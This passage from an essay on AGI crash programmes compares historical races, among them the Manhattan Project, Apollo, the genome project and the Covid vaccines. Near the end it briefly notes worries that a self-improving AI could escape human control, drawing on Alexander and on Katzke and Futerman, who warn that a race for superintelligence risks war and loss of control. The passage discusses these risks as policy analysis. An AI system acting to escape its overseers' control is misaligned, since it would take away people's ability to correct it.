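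Investment in 2026 is weaker evidence for a runway than the lack of investment in 2020 was against one. Companies can profit from better products whether or not AGI ever arrives, and a small chance of an enormous gain can justify a large investment. Levin and Maas accept the second point for states, saying that the possibility of a successful sprint would deserve attention even if nine out of ten sprints were premature.

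Funders also copy and fear one another. DARPA won support for Strategic Computing partly because Congress was worried about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was on the wrong track. If five companies each spend heavily because the other four do, their spending reflects something closer to one opinion than to five. The Japanese officials, DARPA managers and investors who backed these projects and expert-system companies in the 1980s were well informed by the standards of their day.

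The test could have failed in 2020 too. If developers reach AGI by scaling up and refining the methods of that time, then the field was already ready for a crash programme, or nearly ready, when almost no one who could have funded one thought so.

### Do known methods suffice?

The best argument that AGI is now an engineering problem starts from Schwartz's complaint that AI had no unifying principle that worked across many subjects. Training large neural networks is arguably such a principle, since much the same procedure produces systems that translate, write software and recognise images. Nobody has to write the rules by hand, either. To score well on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of each game for itself, which an expert system could not do.

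People can hold this view without claiming that researchers already have every idea they will need. Levin and Maas allow for theoretical difficulties on the runway, as long as a large number of well-paid computer scientists can be expected to solve them. Researchers have found many improvements to neural networks in the ordinary course of their work, and optimists expect them to find the rest the same way. Several other signs that Levin and Maas list also look favourable. Progress depends heavily on equipment that money can buy, laboratories can try many approaches in parallel, and computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming within seconds.

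Sceptics think something deeper is missing. Bach complains that today's systems need to read far too much, which suggests a difference in how they learn that a bigger computer might not remove. Sutskever's bet on new ideas carries some weight because he helped build the case for scale. But he also runs a laboratory that cannot outspend its rivals, so he has an interest in believing that ideas matter more.

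Astra does much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it can keep its earlier reasoning. To an optimist, this means that ordinary engineering can fix a weakness in memory. A sceptic can answer that the system still relies on notes where a person would have learned something lasting, and that such arrangements are the clever programming Schwartz warned about. The benchmark can't settle this disagreement. Better evidence would come from long jobs in unfamiliar surroundings, where a system has to improve with experience and can't quickly check whether it is right.

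The case for a crash programme is weakest for long-running jobs. A laboratory that wants a better AI programmer has a clear target and rapid feedback, and can expect extra compute to help. A laboratory that wants an AI system able to run a hospital for a year may have to wait a year to find out whether it has succeeded, and there is no agreed list of the sub-problems it would need to solve. Some valuable parts of AGI are probably ready for a crash programme already, but AGI as a whole may not be.

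If one deep idea is still missing, the money now going into data centres may not be wasted. A researcher with the right idea in 1983 would have had no machine able to run it, but such machines now exist, and whoever controls them could try a new idea at full scale within months. A small laboratory might find the idea first but still need a larger company's chips to use it.

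## Did the Manhattan Project outrun ordinary progress?

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a crash programme that began at the right moment. Supporters of a national AI project cite it as proof that money and determination can speed up technological progress, while sceptics argue that AI can't repeat the feat. Its dates and costs are known well enough to examine separately how much time it saved, how far ahead of Germany it was, and how long its lead over the Soviet Union lasted.

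The bomb relies on fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other atoms. Wartime scientists knew of two materials that might do this fast enough to explode. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and because it behaves chemically like the rest, enriching uranium (raising the share of uranium-235) takes a vast amount of work. Plutonium forms when natural uranium sits in a working nuclear reactor, and chemists can extract it.

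| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| October 1939 | President Roosevelt sets up a Uranium Committee |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD committee reports that a bomb is practical |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the American project |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team runs the first self-sustaining reactor, in Chicago |
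| September 1944 | The first plutonium-producing reactor at Hanford, Washington, starts up |
| July 1945 | The Trinity test, in New Mexico, sets off the first atomic bomb |
| August 1945 | American bombers destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the bombing of Hiroshima by how seriously the American government took the idea of an atomic bomb. For the first half-year the government did almost nothing. Over the next three years it spent about $15 million, and over the last three about $1.8 billion.

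The early years were slow mainly because the people in charge doubted that a bomb was practical. In 1939 a French physicist had published an estimate that it would need 44 tons of ordinary uranium. Early the next year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough if the bomb used fast neutrons. Their figure was too low, but it made a bomb look practical and led Britain to set up the MAUD committee. The Americans were still thinking about slow neutrons, which would have produced only a weak explosion. When the British sent over the MAUD report, the head of the Uranium Committee filed it away, and his scientists learned of the results only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew in from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014)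 that without this British push the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945.

### What the money bought

By the end of the war the American programme had cost $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. It spent just over half of that in 1944, when its spending peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP. Ord points out that the total equalled nine days of American war spending. The workforce peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, and roughly half a million people worked on the project in total. About two thirds of the money went on construction and only 8 per cent on scientific work, including the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

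One way the project saved time was by pursuing several approaches at once. It developed uranium and plutonium bombs together, and for the uranium bomb it built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One used magnets to separate the atoms, another pumped uranium gas through membranes full of tiny holes, and a third, much smaller plant used differences in temperature. Late in the war the engineers realised that each method worked best at a different stage of enrichment, and they ran the plants in sequence.

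The builders also started before the scientists had finished. Groves's staff began acquiring the land at Hanford in February 1943, two months after Fermi's reactor first ran, when nobody had made more than tiny samples of plutonium. Workers put up the gas plant, one of the largest buildings in the world, while engineers were still struggling to make its membranes. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that this problem kept uranium gas out of the plant until January 1945. By then the magnetic plant had been producing for over a year, though very inefficiently at first.

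Priority over scarce goods mattered as much as cash. The Treasury lent over 12,000 tons of silver for the magnet windings. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to one per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. Groves's contractors could also sustain high turnover. DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, hired over 94,000 workers to keep an average of 22,500.

The plutonium bomb nearly failed because the project first chose a design that would not work with plutonium. The simplest bomb design is a gun that fires one piece of material into another, and the project planned to use it for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons. These would have started the reaction before the two pieces were fully together, and the bomb would have fizzled. By then the project was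 already building Hanford, which would produce plutonium that the planned bomb could not use. The site had 45,000 people in its construction camp and cost about $390 million by the end of 1945.

Two kinds of parallel work saved the project. The uranium bomb could still use the gun design, so there would be a weapon even if the plutonium bomb failed. A few people at Los Alamos had also been exploring implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The laboratory now had to make it work, with detonators synchronised to about a millionth of a second. Ord suspects that if the physicists had known about the difficulty earlier, they might have given up on plutonium.

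The uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. In hindsight, either line of work would have delivered a bomb in August 1945 without the other, and the project could have saved more than half its budget by abandoning the uranium bomb. But nobody could have known that in 1944. The project needed the redundancy to have a high chance of success by a fixed date, as in Scherer's model of parallel research.

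The project did abandon one route, the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it and later became the most efficient method by far. Ord, drawing on an article by the nuclear security specialist R. Scott Kemp, thinks wartime centrifuges could have worked, because the missing improvements were fairly minor and the engineers had settled on a basic design too early. A commenter on van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022) estimates that the project lost about a year as a result. Popp and colleagues are more doubtful, because modern centrifuges needed years of work on materials. Small teams did get centrifuges working soon after the war, which supports Ord's view, but going from a working machine to a factory full of them would have taken much more work.

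### How much sooner than in peacetime?

The project did not speed up the discovery of fission, which made it possible. Wellerstein thinks that if Hahn's group had not found fission, someone else soon would have. He quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who wrote after the war that Philip Abelson, a researcher in his Berkeley laboratory, had been within weeks of finding it. The chain reaction was even easier to think of, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each did so independently within about a week of hearing about fission.

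The project accelerated the engineering, though it is hard to say what the ordinary pace was. In the three years before Groves took charge, the American government spent an average of $5 million a year on the bomb. At that rate, Hanford alone would have taken 78 years to pay for. No company would have built Hanford, since a bomb has no private buyers. In peacetime, the date of the first bomb would have depended almost entirely on when some government decided to pay for one.

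Historians are wary of saying when a bomb would have been built without the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein warns that history is too chaotic for anyone to remove one cause and work out what would have happened. The later nuclear powers give some idea, though. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, tested its first bomb in 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. All three knew that a bomb was possible, and all could read the Smyth Report, an official account of much of the American work, which Groves released within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. The Soviet Union was quicker, but it had stolen the design, and Stalin ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima.

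A peacetime United States would have been richer than any of these countries, but it would have had no proof that an atomic bomb could be built and no wartime pressure to override doubts. If it had committed to a bomb project in the late 1940s and then needed five years, it would have held its first test in the early 1950s. The Manhattan Project therefore seems likely to have brought the bomb forward by at least five years, and quite possibly by ten or more. This is a guess based on other countries' timelines, and it depends mostly on politics.

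The same reasoning suggests that the United States could have gone faster. Popp and colleagues doubt that the groundwork needed the three years from 1939 to 1942, since small groups did most of it on their own initiative and Frisch and Peierls worked out their central argument in days.

### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The German army had taken over uranium research as early as September 1939, and in mid-1942 German and American physicists had made roughly equal progress on reactors. Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago had both built test assemblies that produced more neutrons than they absorbed, though neither could yet sustain a chain reaction.

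The two efforts then diverged very quickly. By December Fermi had over 350 tonnes of graphite and about 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, and his reactor worked. The Germans never got a self-sustaining reactor, although they came close in early 1945. If they had succeeded that spring and then moved as fast as the Americans did after Fermi's success, they would have had a bomb around the end of 1947, more than two years after the Americans. The real American lead must have been much larger, because Germany had no Hanford under construction and its entire uranium research program cost about 10 million marks, a two-hundredth of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket.

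A common explanation for the German failure is a mistake about graphite, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. German physicists measured graphite, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that came from a single plant in Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant. Ord presents this as an error that nobody went back to check. Popp and colleagues reply that the measurement was correct, because German graphite was less pure than American graphite, and that heavy water was therefore the sensible choice.

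They think the effort stalled for a simpler reason: Germany never began a bomb programme. No German physicist produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls calculation, so officials had no basis for a decision. Scientists realised in 1940 that a reactor would make a new explosive element, but an army report from February 1942 shows that nobody had followed this up. After the quick victory over France a new weapon seemed unnecessary, and by December 1941, when the war in Russia was going badly, the army wanted only research that would be useful before the war ended. Popp and colleagues give a determined plutonium project a slim chance of success if it had started by about mid-1940. The historian Mark Walker, whose work they criticise, thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had. Both he and Popp's group agree that the German state never made the industrial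 effort a bomb required.

So the Americans won by a wide margin against an opponent that, unknown to them, was not really racing. Peierls found one clue when he went through the German physics journals during the war and saw that the leading physicists were publishing ordinary research. This reassured him, but no prudent officer would have cancelled the project on that evidence.

The bomb came too late to be used against Germany, which surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity and three months before Hiroshima. The United States had put the war in Europe first from the start, and Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that the government would have rejected such an expensive project if anyone had said it would not help there. The commenter who regretted the centrifuge counts the project as a failure because it missed the war with Germany. Van Merwijk answers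 that the better test is whether the Allies got the bomb before an enemy did. Fear of an enemy bomb did start the work, but this test was easy to pass because no enemy was close. Judged by whether it was ready for use against Germany, the project was three months late. Ord says that the Uranium Committee kept the MAUD report from American scientists for five months, so reading that one document sooner might have gained as much time as the final year's spending.

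### Four years ahead of the Soviet Union

The American monopoly lasted from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, a little over four years. According to Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, the consensus among American officials and scientists had been that a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953.

Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb since September 1941, when John Cairncross, a civil servant in London, passed on a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists learned of it. In 1943 spies told Moscow that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that it would produce plutonium for a bomb, both of which Soviet physicists had missed. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had handed over a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an official American history, calls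 the device that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 virtually identical in design to the one tested at Trinity.

The same history concludes that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Ord gives the usual range as one to two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) paraphrases David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet project, as believing that espionage saved the Soviets "months or even years". Without spies, then, the American lead would probably have been five to six years.

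These figures are less certain than they look. Ord traces the two-year estimate to the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Americans published the information. But in 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, so it could do little with the news. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the project, thought that uranium captured in Germany let him build his first plutonium-producing reactor about a year sooner. If a shortage of uranium was delaying him, some of the design time saved by spying would have been spent waiting for uranium.

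The Americans gave away a good deal without any help from spies. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. The Smyth Report revealed more than Groves intended. Its first printing mentioned that a by-product of fission can stop a reactor, the second left the sentence out, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that the point must be important. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible at all, and so spurred on the project's closest rival. Stalin then authorised a crash programme in which Kurchatov could have anything he asked for, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

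By the end of 1945, the United States was only slightly ahead of the Soviet Union in ideas, but the first Soviet bomb test was still nearly four years away. Kurchatov largely knew what to build. He spent those years finding uranium, some of it from Central Asian mines worked by prisoners, and building the reactors and factories.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Manhattan Project could outrun ordinary progress by so much mainly because the bomb had one customer and no commercial rivals. Without a government, nobody would have built the plutonium plant at Hanford, and nearly all of the project's other work would also have gone undone. AI companies, by contrast, already spend on the scale of the Apollo program because they expect to sell the results. A government that matched that spending would be adding to a field that already moves fast, and would have to hire people from it.

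The target was also unusually clear by the time the large spending began. The commenter on van Merwijk's post reduces the uranium bomb to two unknown numbers, how much uranium-235 it needs and how fast a plant can separate it. Dividing the first by the second gives the time needed to produce enough for a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and in the last months of 1945 Oak Ridge produced about 37 kilograms a month, enough for a bomb every seven or eight weeks. The designers trusted the theory enough to use the uranium bomb without testing it first. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AGI, and, as Martin and Halina objected, AGI also has no equivalent of the Trinity test.

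The Manhattan Project cost far more than early estimates suggested, however. The MAUD report estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, and the real ones cost more than forty times that. Vannevar Bush, the official who won Roosevelt's approval for the larger effort, guessed $400 million for the whole project, less than a quarter of the eventual bill. The project survived such errors because hardly anyone knew about them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Roosevelt paid for the early work out of special funds, and officials turned away congressmen who tried to find out where the money was going. The physicist Gino Segre, whose uncle worked on the bomb, told the World Science Festival that there were "no committees, no evaluations" and that it could happen only in wartime. In peacetime, an AI project that went several times over its estimated budget would have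 a harder time surviving, whether it answered to Congress or to shareholders.

Secrecy would probably work less well, too. Ord infers from the Soviet case that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its main ideas between two months and two years after discovering them. He expects a company in peacetime to have more trouble protecting its ideas.

The case for a long lead therefore depends on what spies can't steal. For the bomb this was uranium and factories, and for AI it would be chips, data centres and power stations. Fuchs could pass on only a description of the bomb, and the Soviet Union needed years to turn it into a weapon. But a trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief who copies it has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

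## What happened in other technology races?

The race to build the atomic bomb was unusual because Germany, the feared rival, hardly tried to build one. In other races both sides tried hard, and the side with more money sometimes lost.

### Langley and the Wright brothers

Samuel Langley ran the Smithsonian Institution, which made him something like the chief scientist of the United States. In May 1896 his steam-powered model, Aerodrome No. 5, flew 3,300 feet over the Potomac. According to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn't Have the Right Stuff*, this was the first successful unpiloted flight by an engine-driven, heavier-than-air machine of substantial size. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person. In a letter reprinted in *Manned Flight Attempts*, Langley wrote that he was also using private money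 and a Smithsonian endowment. His competitors Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, spent roughly $1,000 of their own money.

Langley's full-size machine fell into the river on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days after the second failure, the Wrights made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

Peter Jakab, a Smithsonian curator, told Air & Space Magazine that Langley had simply scaled up his small models, although the loads on an aircraft grow much faster than its size. Langley also believed flying faster took less power, and he gave the pilot little means of steering. The Wrights saw control as the central problem. They flew a new glider each year from 1900 to 1902 and tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel before they built an engine. Because their experiments cost little, they could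 make many mistakes, whereas Langley needed years to build a machine that he could test only twice.

Langley blamed the launching mechanism. According to *Rebuilding a Reputation*, he had already asked the Army for another $25,000, which it refused after the second crash. The Army concluded that experts would still need years of constant work to build a practical machine along these lines. It was right about Langley's design, but the Wrights had a better one.

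Langley's project neither took the lead in piloted flight nor produced a sudden advance in it. It may have slightly sped up the arrival of flight by encouraging its competitors. Tom Crouch, another Smithsonian curator, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* that Langley's reputation and his flying models helped convince the Wrights that piloted flight was possible.

The Wrights flew a full circle in September 1904, more than three years before anyone in Europe did so in January 1908. But they feared imitators, so they stopped flying between October 1905 and May 1908 while they looked for buyers. In July 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in a French aeroplane, and in the First World War most American combat pilots flew French or British machines. Whether the Wrights achieved a discontinuity depends on the measure. By distance they did not, since Langley's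 model had flown nearly four times as far in 1896 as their longest flight of 1903. Controlled flight with a pilot was new, but there is no good earlier series to compare it with.

### From Sputnik to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the United States followed with Explorer 1 almost four months later. On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Both Soviet successes led the Americans to spend more. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) attributes the creation of NASA to Sputnik and notes that Congress decided to fund Apollo only after Gagarin's flight.

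President Kennedy asked his advisers for a contest that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun suggested a Moon landing because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, which largely cancelled their head start. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years after Kennedy set the goal. Apollo flew eleven crewed missions between 1968 and 1972 and put twelve people on the Moon, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*.

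The Soviet leadership did not commit to a Moon landing until 1964, spent much less than the Americans, and let rival design bureaus fight over the work. Its rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its test flights. No country except the United States has landed anyone on the Moon, so the American clock-time lead is more than 57 years. That lead is a poor measure of how hard the Americans were to catch, because the Soviets gave up and built space stations instead.

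Apollo also produced an enormous discontinuity in the record for how far people had travelled from Earth. Gagarin reached an altitude of 327 kilometres in 1961, and by September 1966 the record was 1,369, a gain of about 190 kilometres a year. In December 1968 Apollo 8 went about 377,000 kilometres from Earth, more than 1,900 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet the jump surprised almost nobody, because Kennedy had announced the plan in 1961.

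The acceleration was probably large too. There was no commercial demand for Moon landings, and they stopped when the government stopped paying. At the ordinary pace, people might not have reached the Moon in the twentieth century.

Estimates of Apollo's peak cost differ between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of GDP because some count only Apollo and others count all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service divides the $3.0 billion NASA spent on Apollo in fiscal year 1966 by a GDP of roughly $760 billion, which gives 0.4 per cent. Levin and Maas use the same figure. Berg and Ho use 0.8 per cent, which includes NASA's other work, such as planetary probes and aircraft research. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's total that year at $4.5 billion, or 0.6 per cent, but this appears to be the agency's research and development budget alone. Its full outlays were about $5.9 billion, or 0.8 per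 cent. An AI project on the same scale today would cost about $122 billion a year by the lower estimate and $244 billion by the higher one.

Estimates of the total cost vary for similar reasons. NASA puts Apollo at $19.4 billion. Casey Dreier, who compiled the costs for The Planetary Society, puts the whole lunar effort at $28.0 billion ($326 billion in 2024 dollars) because he includes preparatory programmes such as Gemini.

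### The human genome

In 1990 the Human Genome Project set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. The American government paid for most of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, was another large funder. In May 1998, when the project had finished only a few per cent of the genome, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company, soon named Celera, would do the job in three years for around $300 million.

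Sequencing machines could read only several hundred letters at a time, so both sides had to break the DNA into short fragments. The public project first cut the genome into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and then broke up each piece separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used a computer to fit tens of millions of fragments together. This skipped years of mapping, but a computer can easily put a fragment in the wrong place when the same sequence occurs many times in the genome.

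Celera's parent company sold the same machines to both sides, so Celera had no lasting advantage in equipment. It did have more information, because the public laboratories posted new sequences online within a day, and Celera used them while keeping its own data private. How well Celera's method would have worked without the public data is still in dispute.

In response, the Wellcome Trust raised its funding for the public project within days, and the project's leaders later moved the target for a rough draft to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in the same week of February 2001. The public draft still had about 150,000 gaps. In April 2003 the public project declared the genome complete, two years ahead of its original schedule, although about 8 per cent was beyond the technology of the time and was not read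 until 2022.

The company that set out to beat the public project negotiated a tie and gained no lead in time. It probably did speed up the result. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), thinks competition from Venter gave the public project a boost. The finished genome came two years ahead of the original schedule, which is a rough upper limit on the time competition saved, since better machines would have saved some of it anyway. Progress showed no clear discontinuity. The share of the genome that was public in at least rough form rose from about a tenth to nine tenths in roughly fifteen months, but output had already been growing exponentially, and the laboratories had planned much of the expansion.

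Celera had hoped to sell access to its data, but this was hard because a competitor was giving away similar data. Venter left in 2002, and the company made its human sequence public in 2005.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Within days, the American company Moderna and government scientists had designed a vaccine made of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries temporary instructions for making a protein. They could move so quickly because researchers had worked on such vaccines for decades before the pandemic, and had learned from related viruses which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

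The American government started Operation Warp Speed that May and had committed about $18 billion to it by the end of the year. The programme backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, so that it could still succeed if one vaccine or even one whole technology failed. This is almost exactly Scherer's parallel research. The programme also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, just as Groves had built Hanford before his scientists finished their work.

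Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech reported the first success in a large trial of a Covid-19 vaccine on 9 November 2020. Moderna reported a week later, and American regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December. Pfizer had taken no Warp Speed money for development, though it had an American order for 100 million doses worth $1.95 billion, and BioNTech had up to €375 million from the German government. Russia had approved a vaccine in August and named it Sputnik V, but a government can be first by requiring less evidence, and Russia gave its approval before the large trial.

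The winning vaccine thus led by about a week. Development was much faster than before, as the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. But the speedup came from the field as a whole rather than from Warp Speed, since Pfizer matched the pace without the programme's development money. Warp Speed therefore probably did little to bring forward the first vaccine. It helped Moderna much more, by paying for its large trial, and it brought forward millions of doses. It also funded other vaccine technologies as insurance, which turned out to be unnecessary because the first technology to finish worked.

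Money could not speed up some steps in developing the Covid-19 vaccines. Each trial had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus by chance, and Pfizer's first analysis rested on 94 cases. The trials therefore finished sooner because infections were high in autumn 2020.

Distributing the vaccines was a separate race. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 and managed about three million. Israel, which had no successful vaccine of its own, bought Pfizer's early and offered the company data on the results. By the end of February 2021, about half of Israelis had received a first dose, compared with about one in twenty people in Germany, where BioNTech had developed the vaccine.

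### How long leads last

Bostrom compares when countries acquired strategic technologies and finds that leads in the twentieth century typically lasted from a few months to a few years. He estimates that the American lead on the atomic bomb was 49 months. The table gives dates from histories of the other races and adds the Moon landing. Bostrom's years agree well with these histories, but in several rows the gap depends on what counts as finishing.

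| Technology | First | Second | Gap | With another finish line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 3 years | 9 months, counting a partly fusion-powered Soviet bomb of August 1953 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | US, September 1959 | USSR, January 1960 | 4 months | USSR first by 15 months, counting long-range test flights |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | |
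| Human spaceflight | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 23 days | 10 months, counting only flights into orbit |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads, in service | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | about 5 years | |
| People on the Moon | US, July 1969 | nobody yet | over 57 years | |

Even the winner of the race to build a hydrogen bomb is debatable. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aeroplane could have carried it. The Soviet Union dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955, and the United States did not test a comparable bomb that way until the following May. A country can be ahead in laboratory demonstrations and behind in usable weapons, so it is risky to speak of a single lead in AI when a benchmark result, a product and a military system may arrive at different times.

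The short gaps are also not fully independent of one another. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Gagarin on versions of its first intercontinental missile, so three rows of the table largely describe a single contest to build big rockets.

The gap between first and second place also depends on the number of serious competitors. Bostrom points out that if finishing times follow a bell curve, the expected gap shrinks slowly as more projects enter. If the standard deviation is two years, the expected gap is about 2.3 years with two projects, 1.3 years with five and 1.1 years with ten. The Cold War races had two serious contenders, so on this model a race among five similar AI companies should produce a gap a little over half as long, even if none copies another.

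Copying shortens leads further. A follower knows that the technology is possible, can read what the leader publishes, and may have spies. Bostrom compares the follower to a cyclist who shelters from the wind behind the leader. But a country that falls too far behind may be unable to use what it copies. China did keep silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, although news and people travelled much more slowly then.

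He suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new factories. Cryptographers at Britain's signals intelligence agency had the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s. This technique lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. The agency did almost nothing with its secret lead of several years, while the public versions later secured online shopping and banking.

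### Are most technologies races at all?

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that developing a technology first rarely lets a country dominate the others. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, and Karl Benz or Henry Ford the car race. They got rich, but their countries did not come to rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity and cars. Computers followed a similar path. Alexander says people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has the bomb or lacks it. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI rather than none.

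He makes an exception for an AI system that reaches a threshold at which it can rapidly improve itself, which might make a lead of months overwhelming overnight. But he argues that anyone who expects this should worry far more about losing control of the system than about who builds it first. He objects to people who call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety but oppose delay because the race must be won. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks war between great powers and loss of control of the system.

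A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that electricity, cars and computers were all races with winners. In his account, America dominated car-making from about 1900 until the 1960s, and Germany's weakness in it hurt the country in the Second World War, when its army depended on horses while the Americans had trucks. In the 1970s the Soviet Union gave up on its own computer designs and stole Western ones. Alexander asked how to tell a country that merely came first from one whose victory left the loser seriously worse off. The commenter said the advantages lasted a few decades, which was long enough to matter in two world wars. Others objected that Germany was short of oil and industry in general, so its lack of trucks resulted from a weaker economy and not from losing a technology race.

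The car example supports both sides, because "winning" can mean inventing something or making a great deal of it. Benz patented his car in Germany in 1886, but being first did little for the German army. America's advantage came from mass production a generation later. If AI follows this pattern, having many chips, cheap electricity and businesses that know how to use AI could matter more than having the best model a year early. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that a country might gain a decisive advantage by winning the races for deployment and infrastructure without winning the race for the best model. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano writes that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology, because it is worth more when more people use it.

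Alexander's history shows that followers eventually catch up, but his critics worry about what happens before they do. RAND models two economies competing over AGI and tracks the gaps in how good their technology is, how intensively they use it, and how much hardware they have. If better technology raises income, and income buys more hardware and research, a temporary lead can grow and become lasting. This is a model rather than a forecast, but it describes a mechanism that Alexander's examples don't rule out.

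Aschenbrenner goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a short time. As an example of what such a lead can do, he cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years routed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest. A lead of decades can therefore be decisive, but Alexander doubts that a lead of months in AI could turn into decades of progress in weapons, and no race in the table offers a precedent for that.

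### Failures that nobody remembers

Anyone who judges crash programmes by famous races will overrate them, because successes are easier to remember than failures. Suppose governments start 100 crash programmes and 20 succeed. If people remember nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and 8 failures, and conclude that about 70 per cent of such programmes succeed, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

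Large government programs can fall far short of their goals, as one did in American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. President Carter called the effort to develop new energy technology the moral equivalent of war. The Congressional Research Service puts government spending on it between 1974 and 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than the $98 billion for Apollo or the $22 billion for the Manhattan Project, though spread over 35 years. Part of the effort was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was supposed to make liquid fuel from coal and shale on a scale that private companies would not risk. Congress set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. The corporation never came close, and it closed in 1986 after oil prices fell, the Reagan administration withdrew its support and the project ran into environmental and administrative trouble.

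The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons why energy research differed from the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Apollo had one clear goal, while energy research had to deliver fuel that was secure, clean and commercially competitive. The government was the only customer for a bomb or a Moon landing, but energy technology had to attract private buyers. The energy programme's budget also peaked at only 0.1 per cent of GDP, a quarter of the share that the other two reached, so it was not a fair test of a full crash programme.

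Other failures are almost forgotten. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. In 1958 a leading aviation magazine reported that the Soviets were already flying one. The report was false, and no American aircraft ever flew on nuclear power either. The failed AI programmes of the 1980s are also almost forgotten.

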